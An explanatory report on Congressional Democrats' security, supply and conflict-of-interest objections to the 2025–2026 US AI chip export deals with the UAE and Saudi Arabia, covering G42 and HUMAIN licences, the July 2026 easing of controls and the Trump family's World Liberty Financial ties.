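# Congressional Democrats' objections to the 2025 AI chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

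## What the UAE and Saudi Arabia were offered, and what was licensed

In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced deals that would let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy very large numbers of advanced American AI chips. Democrats in Congress argued that China could get the chips or use them. They also objected because Emirati money had gone into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

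AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, and a large data centre holds tens of thousands of them. Electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run, so developers usually state a project's size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of power. Gulf governments wanted the best chips, especially those from the American company Nvidia, because they hoped to become the world's third centre of AI after the United States and China.

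### How chip export licensing works

An American company needs an export licence to sell its best AI chips to a buyer in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. The licence is the Commerce Department's permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer abroad. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, US export control law has the department keep a list of controlled items. The department can require a licence to export a listed item, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a country.

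The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules and grants the licences. It can attach conditions to a licence and check later whether the buyer has kept them. Other departments can slow a decision. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in the online law and policy journal Just Security, attributes the slow pace of Gulf approvals in 2025 partly to concerns across the bureaucracy, including hints from the State Department that it still worried about sending sensitive technology to the UAE.

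### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration added further chip restrictions through the AI Diffusion Rule. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, says the rule was meant to limit adversaries' access to what they need to build advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The rule divided countries into three tiers. Those in the top tier could import chips without limit, those in the middle tier faced caps, and "countries of concern" could import none. The UAE was in the middle tier, according to *American National Security For Sale*, a report by the Democratic members of the Senate Banking Committee. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* noted that Saudi Arabia also faced restrictions.

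The Senate Democrats, citing a Reuters story of 14 May 2025, said the UAE could get three or four times as many chips after the Biden rule's end as it could have otherwise. If that multiple refers to the plan for 500,000 chips a year in the same story, the UAE could have imported roughly 125,000 to 170,000 a year under the rule. This is a rough inference, but it suggests the rule would have let the UAE build on a considerable scale.

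On 7 May 2025 the administration said it would rescind and replace the rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". It announced the rescission on 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, in the BIS release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The bureau's head, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and BIS promised to issue a regulation formalising the rescission and, later, a replacement rule.

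The caps ended in practice on 13 May 2025, before they had bound anyone. BIS had still not formally repealed them by March 2026, although many accounts give 13 May as the date of repeal. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for a ruling on the announcement's legal status in November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Commerce then told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the rule, which would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until that process was complete. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

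Even after the caps ended, older Biden-era controls still required government approval for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, as Just Security pointed out. According to Axios, guidance that BIS issued in the week of Trump's Gulf trip meant the new deals would need the Commerce Department's approval. The Senate Democrats' report treats the removal of the caps as enough to clear the way for giant Emirati supercomputers, but G42, the main Emirati buyer, waited another six months for a licence.

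### The companies and officials

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Democrats base their conflict-of-interest charge on his investments in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. He also chairs MGX, a state-backed technology investment firm in Abu Dhabi. HUMAIN is a Saudi AI company owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

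David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", was in Saudi Arabia the week of the announcements, where he argued for fewer restrictions on chips. Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy to the Middle East, had co-founded the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial with his sons and the Trumps.

### The announcements of May 2025

Both sides of the dispute use the phrase "the chip deals" for four different stages, and a project can stall at any of them. In an announcement, a company or government says what it intends to do. In a framework agreement, two governments set out the terms on which they mean to cooperate, but the agreement doesn't permit anyone to ship chips. A licence permits shipments to a named buyer, up to a stated quantity and usually on conditions. The last stage is shipment, when the hardware arrives at the buyer's data centre. Almost everything that made news in May 2025 was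 an announcement or a framework agreement.

Most of the announcements about Saudi Arabia came from companies. Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 of its advanced chips to HUMAIN for a 500-megawatt data centre. Its rival AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with HUMAIN, and the chip designer Qualcomm signed a memorandum of understanding. Amazon and HUMAIN said they would invest more than $5 billion in an "AI zone" with Amazon's cloud servers, training programmes and AI software for the Saudi government. Just Security cites a press release in which HUMAIN touted 600,000 chips over three years.

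The chip figures reported for the UAE were still under negotiation, and the best-known one came from unnamed sources, not an official announcement. On 14 May, Reuters cited those sources in reporting that the two governments had a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of which (100,000 a year) would go to G42. Senate Banking Democrats list this in their chronology as "The U.S. announces a preliminary agreement", but their endnotes cite the Reuters story, whose headline described the United States as only "close to" letting the chips in. The same endnotes list a 6 June Reuters report in which sources called the deal for the data centre campus "far from finalised". Axios reported that a deal for more than a million chips was under consideration.

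The official announcement followed on 15 May, when Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site with five gigawatts of capacity, starting with one gigawatt, and calls it the largest such campus outside the United States. G42 would build it and American companies would help to operate it. Under a new framework for the project, the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership", the two governments promised measures against diversion, meaning the transfer of chips from an approved buyer to someone barred from having them. They also promised tighter "know-your-customer" checks, by which a data centre's operator verifies who is using it, and said the computing power was reserved for "US hyperscalers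 and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres under Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The first gigawatt of the campus is Stargate UAE, a computing cluster that G42 (2025) says it is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners. Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion.

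### The authorisation of 19 November 2025

Six months after Trump's visit, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that it had authorised exports to two Gulf companies, G42 and HUMAIN. Both companies could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, a chip in Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported the same day that the 35,000 limit applies to each company separately. Because the limit is set by equivalent computing power, a company that bought weaker chips could import more than 35,000 of them.

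Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not spell them out. It said BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so the two sides may not have settled every detail by then. In Bloomberg's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, Hawkins reports that people familiar with the approvals would not elaborate on the conditions. The department gave a little more detail a year later in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), which announced a similar deal. It said its earlier deals in the region also had requirements on physical access, remote access (using chips over a network without possessing them) and know-your-customer checks.

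Concerns about investment, as well as security, apparently delayed the approvals. According to Just Security, the department reportedly granted them only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges.

Set against the figures from May, the authorisation was small for the UAE and rather different for Saudi Arabia:

| Figure under discussion | Chips | 35,000 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
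| UAE, whole country, per year | 500,000 | 7% |
| G42's part of that, per year | 100,000 | 35% |
| HUMAIN's stated ambition, over three years | 600,000 | about 6% |
| Nvidia's announced shipment to HUMAIN | 18,000 | 194% |

The 7% figure compares G42's licence with a total for the whole country, most of which was never meant for G42. The 35% figure is a fairer measure of what G42 got, but it compares a single authorisation with a quantity that was supposed to recur every year. HUMAIN received permission for nearly twice the shipment that Nvidia had announced, but only a small part of what HUMAIN said it wanted.

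Just Security estimates that 35,000 of these chips, the number Commerce authorised for G42, would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts. At that ratio, the five-gigawatt campus would hold about 1.75 million chips, 50 times the number authorised for G42. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would take about 70,000 chips, twice the number authorised.

The November numbers do not cover all the chips bound for the UAE, because American companies operating data centres there needed their own licences until July 2026, when the administration eased its controls on the country. The Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple and xAI, along with G42 and its subsidiary Core42, among the companies that could then import AI chips and servers without a licence. The 35,000 figure is therefore not a ceiling on American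 chips in the country, and nobody had approved the 500,000 figure.

### Deliveries and Stargate UAE

Shipments lagged behind the licences. Before the July 2026 easing, only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42, and Just Security found no figure for its size. HUMAIN had received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services were reportedly running on them. Because the UAE's main buyers no longer need licences, Commerce's authorisations no longer indicate how many chips go there.

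Construction of Stargate UAE began in 2025 and was still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the first 200 megawatts were due that year, and in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described them as expected in 2026.

By then war had changed the plans for the rest of the campus. After the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that marked Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project. The first phase would go ahead with added protection from air attack, but the remaining capacity would probably be spread across several sites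 around the country instead of the single ten-square-mile campus the two presidents unveiled. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

In October 2026, HUMAIN added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 for an American customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At Just Security's ratio, 84 megawatts corresponds to about 29,000 chips, most of the number Commerce had authorised for the company in November 2025. The July easing did not extend to Saudi Arabia, so HUMAIN's purchases still depended on licences.

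## The security and supply objections, and the administration's answers

Democrats began objecting before Trump had finished his Gulf trip. On 13 May 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, warned that chips sent to the UAE and Saudi Arabia could fall into Chinese hands, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025). Three more detailed objections followed within a week.

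On 15 May Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said on the Senate floor that "this deal screams security risk" and urged the administration to halt it unless it could guarantee that no technology would leak (*Schumer, Gillibrand blast GOP on AI chip deal and Medicaid cut proposal*, 2025). The next day five senators and two representatives, most of them the senior Democrats on defence, intelligence or foreign affairs committees, said in a joint statement that Trump had offered the chips "without credible security assurances" (*Warner, Coons, Shaheen, Reed, Kelly, Himes, Krishnamoorthi on Trump’s Middle East AI*, 2025). On 19 May eight senators led by Schumer and Warren wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, asking the administration to reconsider the deals and alleging that Trump was gaining from them personally (Senate Democrats,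 2025).

Most of the Democrats' allegations apply to Saudi Arabia as much as to the UAE. The exception is the charge about G42's links with China, which concerns only the UAE.

The administration's first answers were general. James Hewitt, a National Security Council spokesman, told Axios that leading the world in AI and keeping the technology from adversaries were "not mutually exclusive". The Cipher Brief quoted Lutnick calling the UAE agreement "a major milestone in achieving President Trump's vision for U.S. AI dominance" and the White House saying that the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion". David Sacks, the AI czar, made the more specific arguments.

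### Moving the chips to China

Schumer treated diversion to China as close to certain, saying that the Chinese Communist Party "sooner or later gets ahold of these American chips" (quoted in JINSA's *Trump Reverses Course on Middle East Tech Policy*).

Sacks thought people worried about chip smuggling had the wrong picture of the hardware. "These are server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons," he told an Amazon conference in June 2025, and he said it was easy to check that they were where they should be (Alper, 2025, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, made the same point about weight in August.

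This is a fair answer to the worry that someone could carry chips out of a working data centre, but it is less convincing about smuggling in general, because a rack holds separate servers that a smuggler can redirect before they are installed. In March 2026 the Justice Department indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over an alleged scheme to divert American AI chips to China. Prosecutors said the scheme had sent "massive quantities of servers" there (The National, 2026). The excerpted charges don't involve the Gulf deals, but if they are true, the equipment's size does little to prevent smuggling.

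Whether anyone checks on the chips matters more. Members of both parties proposed location tracking for chips the week of the announcements, and Sacks's own argument depends on inspection. In July 2026, The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm with History of Tech* reported that the head of BIS had described its enforcement arm as understaffed.

### Using the chips from China

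A Chinese company or military laboratory can rent time on a Gulf data centre over the internet, perhaps through a front company, and train a model there without possessing any chips. Warner and colleagues said Congress had worked to keep the best chips from "those who would grant remote access to China". The eight senators warned that China's military could use Saudi and Emirati computing to train models that would threaten American troops.

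Sacks's point about two-ton racks doesn't address this objection, since remote use doesn't involve moving the racks. The administration's better reply was the May 2025 framework with the UAE, which limited who could use the Abu Dhabi campus. But the two governments left the practical terms open. Just Security noted in 2025 that it was unclear who could use the data centres remotely, what compliance information Washington would receive, or what penalties it could impose for violations.

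The November 2025 licences partly met the objection, since Commerce later said its deals in the region included requirements on remote access. It has not published those requirements, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were. HUMAIN still buys chips under such licences, but G42 no longer does.

### G42's record

Warner and colleagues wrote that G42 had a "well-documented history of cooperation" with China, but they did not cite the documentation. Republicans had the same worry under Biden. In July 2024, two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's Chinese ties in connection with Microsoft's investment in the company. In a May 2025 post reproduced by JINSA, Moolenaar recalled this request and asked for safeguards "before more agreements move forward".

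G42 says it chose the American side. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both countries. Its investment arm said in early 2024 that it had sold its holdings in China.

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that American officials had intelligence from 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, used the report to argue for stronger security standards on AI exports. If the intelligence was right, it counts seriously against G42, but it concerns conduct before the announced break. There is much less public evidence about whether G42 has kept to that break.

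Trump's own officials held up sales because they feared Chinese access to the chips, according to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report relayed by Middle East Eye. The report said they were also weighing whether to sell directly to Sheikh Tahnoon's company.

The eight senators also accused both governments of partnering with Huawei, holding exercises with China's military and building relationships with Chinese military universities. They cited no source for this in the letter's footnotes. The claim about technology ties has some independent support. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* reports that the UAE's TAMM government platform ran on Tencent's cloud and that Huawei's cloud business was helping the Saudi government with a big-data project.

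Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said in June 2025 that the administration had apparently not demanded that the UAE give up its security relationship with China (*Motion to Discharge*, Congressional Record). Reuters has since reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China, a narrower promise than Murphy wanted. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Axios that Gulf states would always be "hedging their bets".

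### Fewer chips for American buyers

The supply objection was that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so a chip sold to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh was one that an American company could not have. The eight senators said that filling the Gulf orders would "likely require deprioritizing U.S. customers", especially start-ups.

The Democrats cited an October 2024 article on Nvidia's backlog and a February 2025 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that his company was out of chips. This evidence showed that chips were scarce, but not that Gulf buyers would get them ahead of American ones. The Democrats also wrote of "millions" of chips, but The Japan Times reported that the companies' agreements covered tens of thousands and that more than a million others were only a possibility.

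Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) argued the opposite in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, that the deals would strengthen American access to computing. If an American company runs its models in Abu Dhabi, the chips still serve an American buyer, and Goodrich, who was otherwise critical, expected American companies to be the largest users in the region. The objection therefore applies most strongly to chips that G42 and HUMAIN buy for themselves.

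The Biden administration had also been willing to export many chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have let a foreign company that met strict security standards buy computing power equal to 320,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, by 2027 (Carnegie Endowment 2025). Carnegie counts a GB200, a Blackwell chip, as about 2.5 H100s. If the GB300 is at least as powerful, G42's licence for 35,000 of them covered the equivalent of about 90,000 H100s or somewhat more, well under a third of that allowance. The 100,000 chips a year discussed for G42 in May 2025 would have used up the allowance in about 15 months. The supply objection was therefore a reasonable response to the reported plan, but it looks overstated against what Commerce licensed that November.

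### Dependence on the Gulf

Democrats also feared that data centres would move abroad. Warner and colleagues compared the resulting dependence to American reliance on Taiwan for advanced semiconductors and, earlier, on the Middle East for oil. Goodrich noted that foreign subsidies had drawn flat-screen, solar and semiconductor production out of the United States. He asked how much control Washington would have over hardware "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert".

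The administration answered in part that the UAE would match its spending at home with investment in American data centres. The eight senators called such promises "illusory".

None of the three May objections concerned missiles, which turned out to be the most immediate danger. Iran hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain early in the 2026 war. In July, Just Security reported that Amazon's cloud servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and that Iranian missiles had struck Amazon's Bahrain sites again after a ceasefire collapsed.

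The war may also have made dependence less likely by making the Gulf a worse place to build data centres. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months on average, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security's analysts assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending. On those assumptions, which they call relatively conservative, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States.

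### Whether China could fill the gap

Sacks's main argument for the deals was that China would make them if the United States did not, as he told Fox Business in May 2025 (*Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*). Warner and colleagues had already called this argument "false," writing that China made fewer AI chips than the deals offered and that its chips were worse.

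The Democrats had the stronger argument on this point, at least for 2025. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that China was so short of chips that every one it sent to the Gulf would leave one fewer at home. Jeffrey Kessler, the administration's own export control chief, told a House committee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to buyers in China. The reported plan for the UAE alone was 500,000 chips a year, all better than Huawei's.

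Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to later years or to services other than chips. Chinese cloud companies were already working for both governments, and a Gulf state that could not get American hardware would have had more reason to keep using them.

### The rule of July 2026

In 2025 the administration could answer many of these objections by pointing to its control over licences. In July 2026 it gave up most of that control for sales to the UAE's main buyers. The change took effect on 10 July, and the Federal Register published it four days later as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

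American export rules sort countries into groups. BIS removed the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which mark concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, and added it to A:5. Countries in A:5 get the broadest access to the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, which lets exporters ship many military and dual-use goods without applying for a licence each time.

The UAE's membership is more limited than that of other A:5 countries. The exception applies only if the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities, and the same condition applies to buying AI chips without a licence. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. A National Law Review article criticised press coverage for missing that BIS had widened the exceptions for named recipients but had not abolished licensing.

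| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips and servers | Military and dual-use goods under the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No licence needed | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI | No licence needed | Yes |
| MGX | Licence needed; BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | No |

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips for G42. G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and if G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. MGX received only a promise of sympathetic treatment, and each of its applications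 is still subject to review.

The change reopened the question of remote access. Just Security's analysts argue that the limits on Chinese use of Emirati data centres disappeared with the licences that imposed them. BIS kept its separate controls on forbidden uses and users, which apply even to approved companies, but they do not replace conditions written for a particular data centre and reports showing whether the operator meets them. Warner and colleagues had said in 2025 that chips should go to trusted companies, in reasonable numbers and under credible security standards. Unlike the November licences, the July rule specifies no number of chips and has no published security conditions specific to G42.

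### Reasons, warnings and questions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the upgrade to the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American-Israeli campaign against Iran. It also cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and its renewed promise to match investment in American AI infrastructure. In the rule itself, BIS calls the UAE a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and notes that the bureau keeps an export control officer there. The stated reasons discuss Iran and its allies at length but do not mention China.

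The Wall Street Journal reported that the chips were a reward for Emirati support in the war. The Commerce Department had come close to saying so. According to the Journal, Emirati officials approached the White House after the campaign began and cited India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major defence partner. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a good partner against Iran did not show that the UAE could keep a data centre secure. His objection seems right, because wartime support is a reason to do the UAE a favour but little evidence about who might log in to its servers.

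Politico reported that Commerce Department staff had warned that the technology could reach China. Warren cited the report in a 5 August letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), and wrote that the administration had reportedly overruled career staff. She added that the UAE, unlike every other A:5 country, belonged to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls. She also cited a Wall Street Journal report that American intelligence had intercepted communications showing that China hoped to steal technology through its relationship with G42. This is evidence of China's intentions, but it does not establish that G42 would cooperate.

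Warren asked Lutnick seven questions. She asked for any analysis Commerce had done of the security risks, of the UAE's history as a transit point for goods bound for China and Iran, and of the chance that Chinese military or intelligence bodies could use G42's chips. She also asked why the UAE qualified for A:5, whether the defence, energy and state departments had taken part or objected, how BIS would prevent diversion without licence applications, and whether other countries outside the international groups would follow. She overstated the change when she wrote that G42 had gained access to "other sensitive U.S. technology", because its entry in the rule covers only advanced computing items.

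House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks followed with a letter on 19 August (Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office, 2026). They asked how the UAE had changed its conduct, including towards China, to justify the upgrade, and requested the text of any agreements on diversion.

Both August letters warn that chips sold under the 2025 deals could reach China, but neither cites a case in which they did. This is only mildly reassuring, because G42 had received no more than a first batch by July 2026, and remote use by a disguised customer would be much harder to detect from outside than missing chips.

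## The Trump family's crypto business and the conflict-of-interest charge

The Democrats' other main objection was that the Trump family's crypto business created a conflict of interest. While Sheikh Tahnoon was seeking American chips for G42, he was linked to two deals with World Liberty Financial, which the Trump and Witkoff families had founded in 2024. Democrats attacked one of them, a payment to a cryptocurrency exchange, in May 2025. The other, the purchase of nearly half of World Liberty, stayed secret until January 2026.

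### The Binance payment

In March 2025 MGX, which Tahnoon also chairs, announced a $2 billion investment in Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. On 1 May World Liberty said that MGX would pay with World Liberty's new stablecoin, USD1. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, in this case one dollar.

MGX used the $2 billion to buy a stake in Binance, and USD1 was only the means of payment. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley described the deal correctly in a June 2025 letter to MGX and Binance, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Many accounts, including CryptoSlate's *Democratic Senators demand probe of Trump officials over WLFI UAE deal*, wrongly say that MGX invested the money in World Liberty.

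World Liberty still gained, because buyers pay a dollar for each new USD1 token and the company keeps the interest on that dollar until a holder redeems the token. At a 4% return, $2 billion yields $80 million a year. Bloomberg estimated that about $30 million of this would go to the Trump family, according to Senate Banking Democrats. The income lasts only while the tokens remain in circulation, so it depended on Binance, which received them from MGX, not redeeming them. Binance still held more than $2 billion of USD1 in July 2025.

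Merkley and Warren had warned that MGX would probably pay the two families "hundreds of millions of dollars" indirectly. That estimate looks too high for the interest alone, since the Trump share would take more than three years to reach $100 million. But the deal also raised the value of USD1 in circulation from $127 million to over $2.1 billion only weeks after the token's launch.

World Liberty's lawyers told the senators on 29 May 2025 that without USD1 the parties would have settled in a foreign currency, most likely Emirati dirhams. That is doubtful, because Reuters had reported in a headline on 12 March, almost two weeks before World Liberty announced USD1, that MGX was buying into Binance "with $2 bln of crypto". Another company's stablecoin was the more likely alternative. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, has said that using USD1 was MGX's decision, according to FintecDaily's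 *Circle 股东、孙宇晨先后起诉，特朗普家族加密生意 WLFI 争议不断* (2026).

Binance also had its own reasons to want Trump's goodwill. It had settled criminal charges in 2023, its founder Changpeng Zhao was reportedly seeking a pardon, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was suing it. The SEC dropped its case on 29 May 2025, and Trump pardoned Zhao that October. Even if someone chose USD1 to win Trump's favour, the aim may have been to help Binance or Zhao rather than to obtain chips.

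### The 49% stake

On 31 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal revealed that Aryam Investment 1, a company backed by Tahnoon, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration. Eric Trump, the president's son, signed for the family. The Journal reported that the first instalment was $250 million, of which about $187 million went to Trump entities and at least $31 million to entities linked to the Witkoffs.

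World Liberty does not dispute that the sale happened. Its spokesman, David Wachsman, defended it as the best thing for the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm*.

Trump's financial disclosure report for 2025, released in June 2026, showed about $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency income. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren attributed $263 million of it to the Emirati purchase. The ownership figures in her letter fit that number. The Trump family's company, DT Marks Defi, holds 38.25% of World Liberty's parent, which is three-quarters of the 51% left after the sale. Three-quarters of the first $250 million is $187.5 million, the amount the Journal reported. Other family members own 30% of DT Marks Defi, which apparently leaves Trump with 70%. Three-quarters of the full $500 million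 is $375 million, and 70% of that is $262.5 million. If this reconstruction is right, the buyers had paid the second $250 million by the end of 2025.

According to Senate Banking Democrats, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board after the purchase. A third G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his G42 job. These positions tied World Liberty more closely to the chip buyer than the Binance payment did.

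| Date | Crypto deals | Chip decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty | |
| 12 March 2025 | Reuters reports MGX's investment in Binance | |
| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty says MGX will pay in USD1 | |
| 13 May 2025 | | Commerce announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 15 May 2025 | | Trump attends the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus |
| 19 November 2025 | | Commerce authorises chips for G42 and HUMAIN |
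| 31 January 2026 | The Journal reveals the stake | |
| 10 July 2026 | | BIS lets G42 import chips without a licence |

### Requests to ethics officials and watchdogs

Democrats were in the minority in both chambers and could not compel anyone to produce documents, so they wrote to officials whose job is to police conflicts of interest.

Merkley and Warren were the first to raise the charge, in early May 2025, before Trump's Gulf trip. They asked the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees executive-branch ethics rules, for an urgent inquiry into the Binance payment. Their questions, listed in *Merkley, Warren* from Senator Merkley's office, included whether any rule stops a president from issuing a stablecoin and whether the State Department had vetted Witkoff's involvement. They noted that Tahnoon had recently met Trump to argue for looser chip controls. They asked for answers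 by 9 May, but Warren's later letters on the subject cite no reply from OGE.

In September 2025 the New York Times published an investigation of the chip and crypto deals, reporting that Witkoff had worked on the chip deal while his family's company sought Emirati money. On 23 September Warren and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked the acting inspectors general of the State and Commerce departments, along with OGE, to investigate Witkoff and Sacks. According to The Hill, they said the two men "may have aided a foreign power's effort" to acquire American technology in exchange for personal benefit.

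The State Department's inspector general replied in December that the office was evaluating the request, according to Chalfant (2025), in *Sacks, Witkoff could face ethics probe over UAE deals*. Middle East Eye's *State Department watchdog asked to investigate Trump officials over UAE chip sales* described the reply as apparently a standard response that did not commit the office to any action.

On 17 November Warren and Chris Murphy wrote to the White House counsel, the White House's ethics official and OGE about Witkoff's financial disclosure form. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2025), identified some specific problems:

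- No ethics official had signed the form, although the deadline for reviewing it had passed in October.
- The form gave 30 June 2025 as the date of his appointment, but he had been meeting foreign officials as Trump's envoy since January.
- It listed World Liberty among many investments in a fund worth over $50 million, without showing how much of the company he still owned.

World Liberty said in May that Witkoff was "fully divesting", but months later the White House said he was still in the process. The senators asked him to say by 1 December whether he had sold his stake, whether he had a waiver, and when he first learned of the Emirati interest in USD1. The long report that Senate Banking Democrats published the following June mentions no answer.

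After the Journal's revelation, Democrats made two more requests. In February 2026 Warren and Andy Kim of New Jersey called for a review of the stake by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led panel that screens foreign purchases for security risks. No review has been announced, but the law keeps CFIUS reviews confidential, so one may have taken place. On 11 February House Oversight Democrats (2026) published a request for the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate Trump's decision "to approve the export of 500,000 advanced AI chips". The request overstated the approval, because Commerce had never licensed that many chips.

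### What the law forbids

The main conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that the official knows will affect their own finances. It also covers the finances of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner and any organisation in which the official serves, but not those of adult children. Witkoff's sons could therefore own any share of World Liberty without putting their father in breach, but his own unsold share could do so.

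A particular matter is one focused on specific people or an identifiable group. G42's licence clearly qualifies, and the negotiations over chips for the UAE probably do too. An effect on Witkoff's finances is harder to show, because a licence for G42 does not obviously make World Liberty more valuable. It would if the Emiratis had made their investment conditional on the chips. Warren and Murphy therefore asked the White House for a legal analysis of whether the investment and the chip agreement were part of the same particular matter.

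Witkoff's role is also disputed. The senators called him "a chief architect" of the deal and cited reporting that he had advocated for the exports. A person close to him told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was briefed on the G42 negotiations but took no part in them, and that he had nothing to do with World Liberty, which his children ran. Receiving a briefing would not normally count as substantial participation, but pressing colleagues to approve the sale could.

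Sacks had an ethics waiver. Section 208 allows the official responsible for an appointment to grant a waiver after deciding that the person's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work, and the waiver protects them only for the interests it covers. The case against Sacks was less direct than the one against Witkoff, since The Hill said the possible benefit was to his work as a venture capitalist. The White House has said that both men followed the ethics rules.

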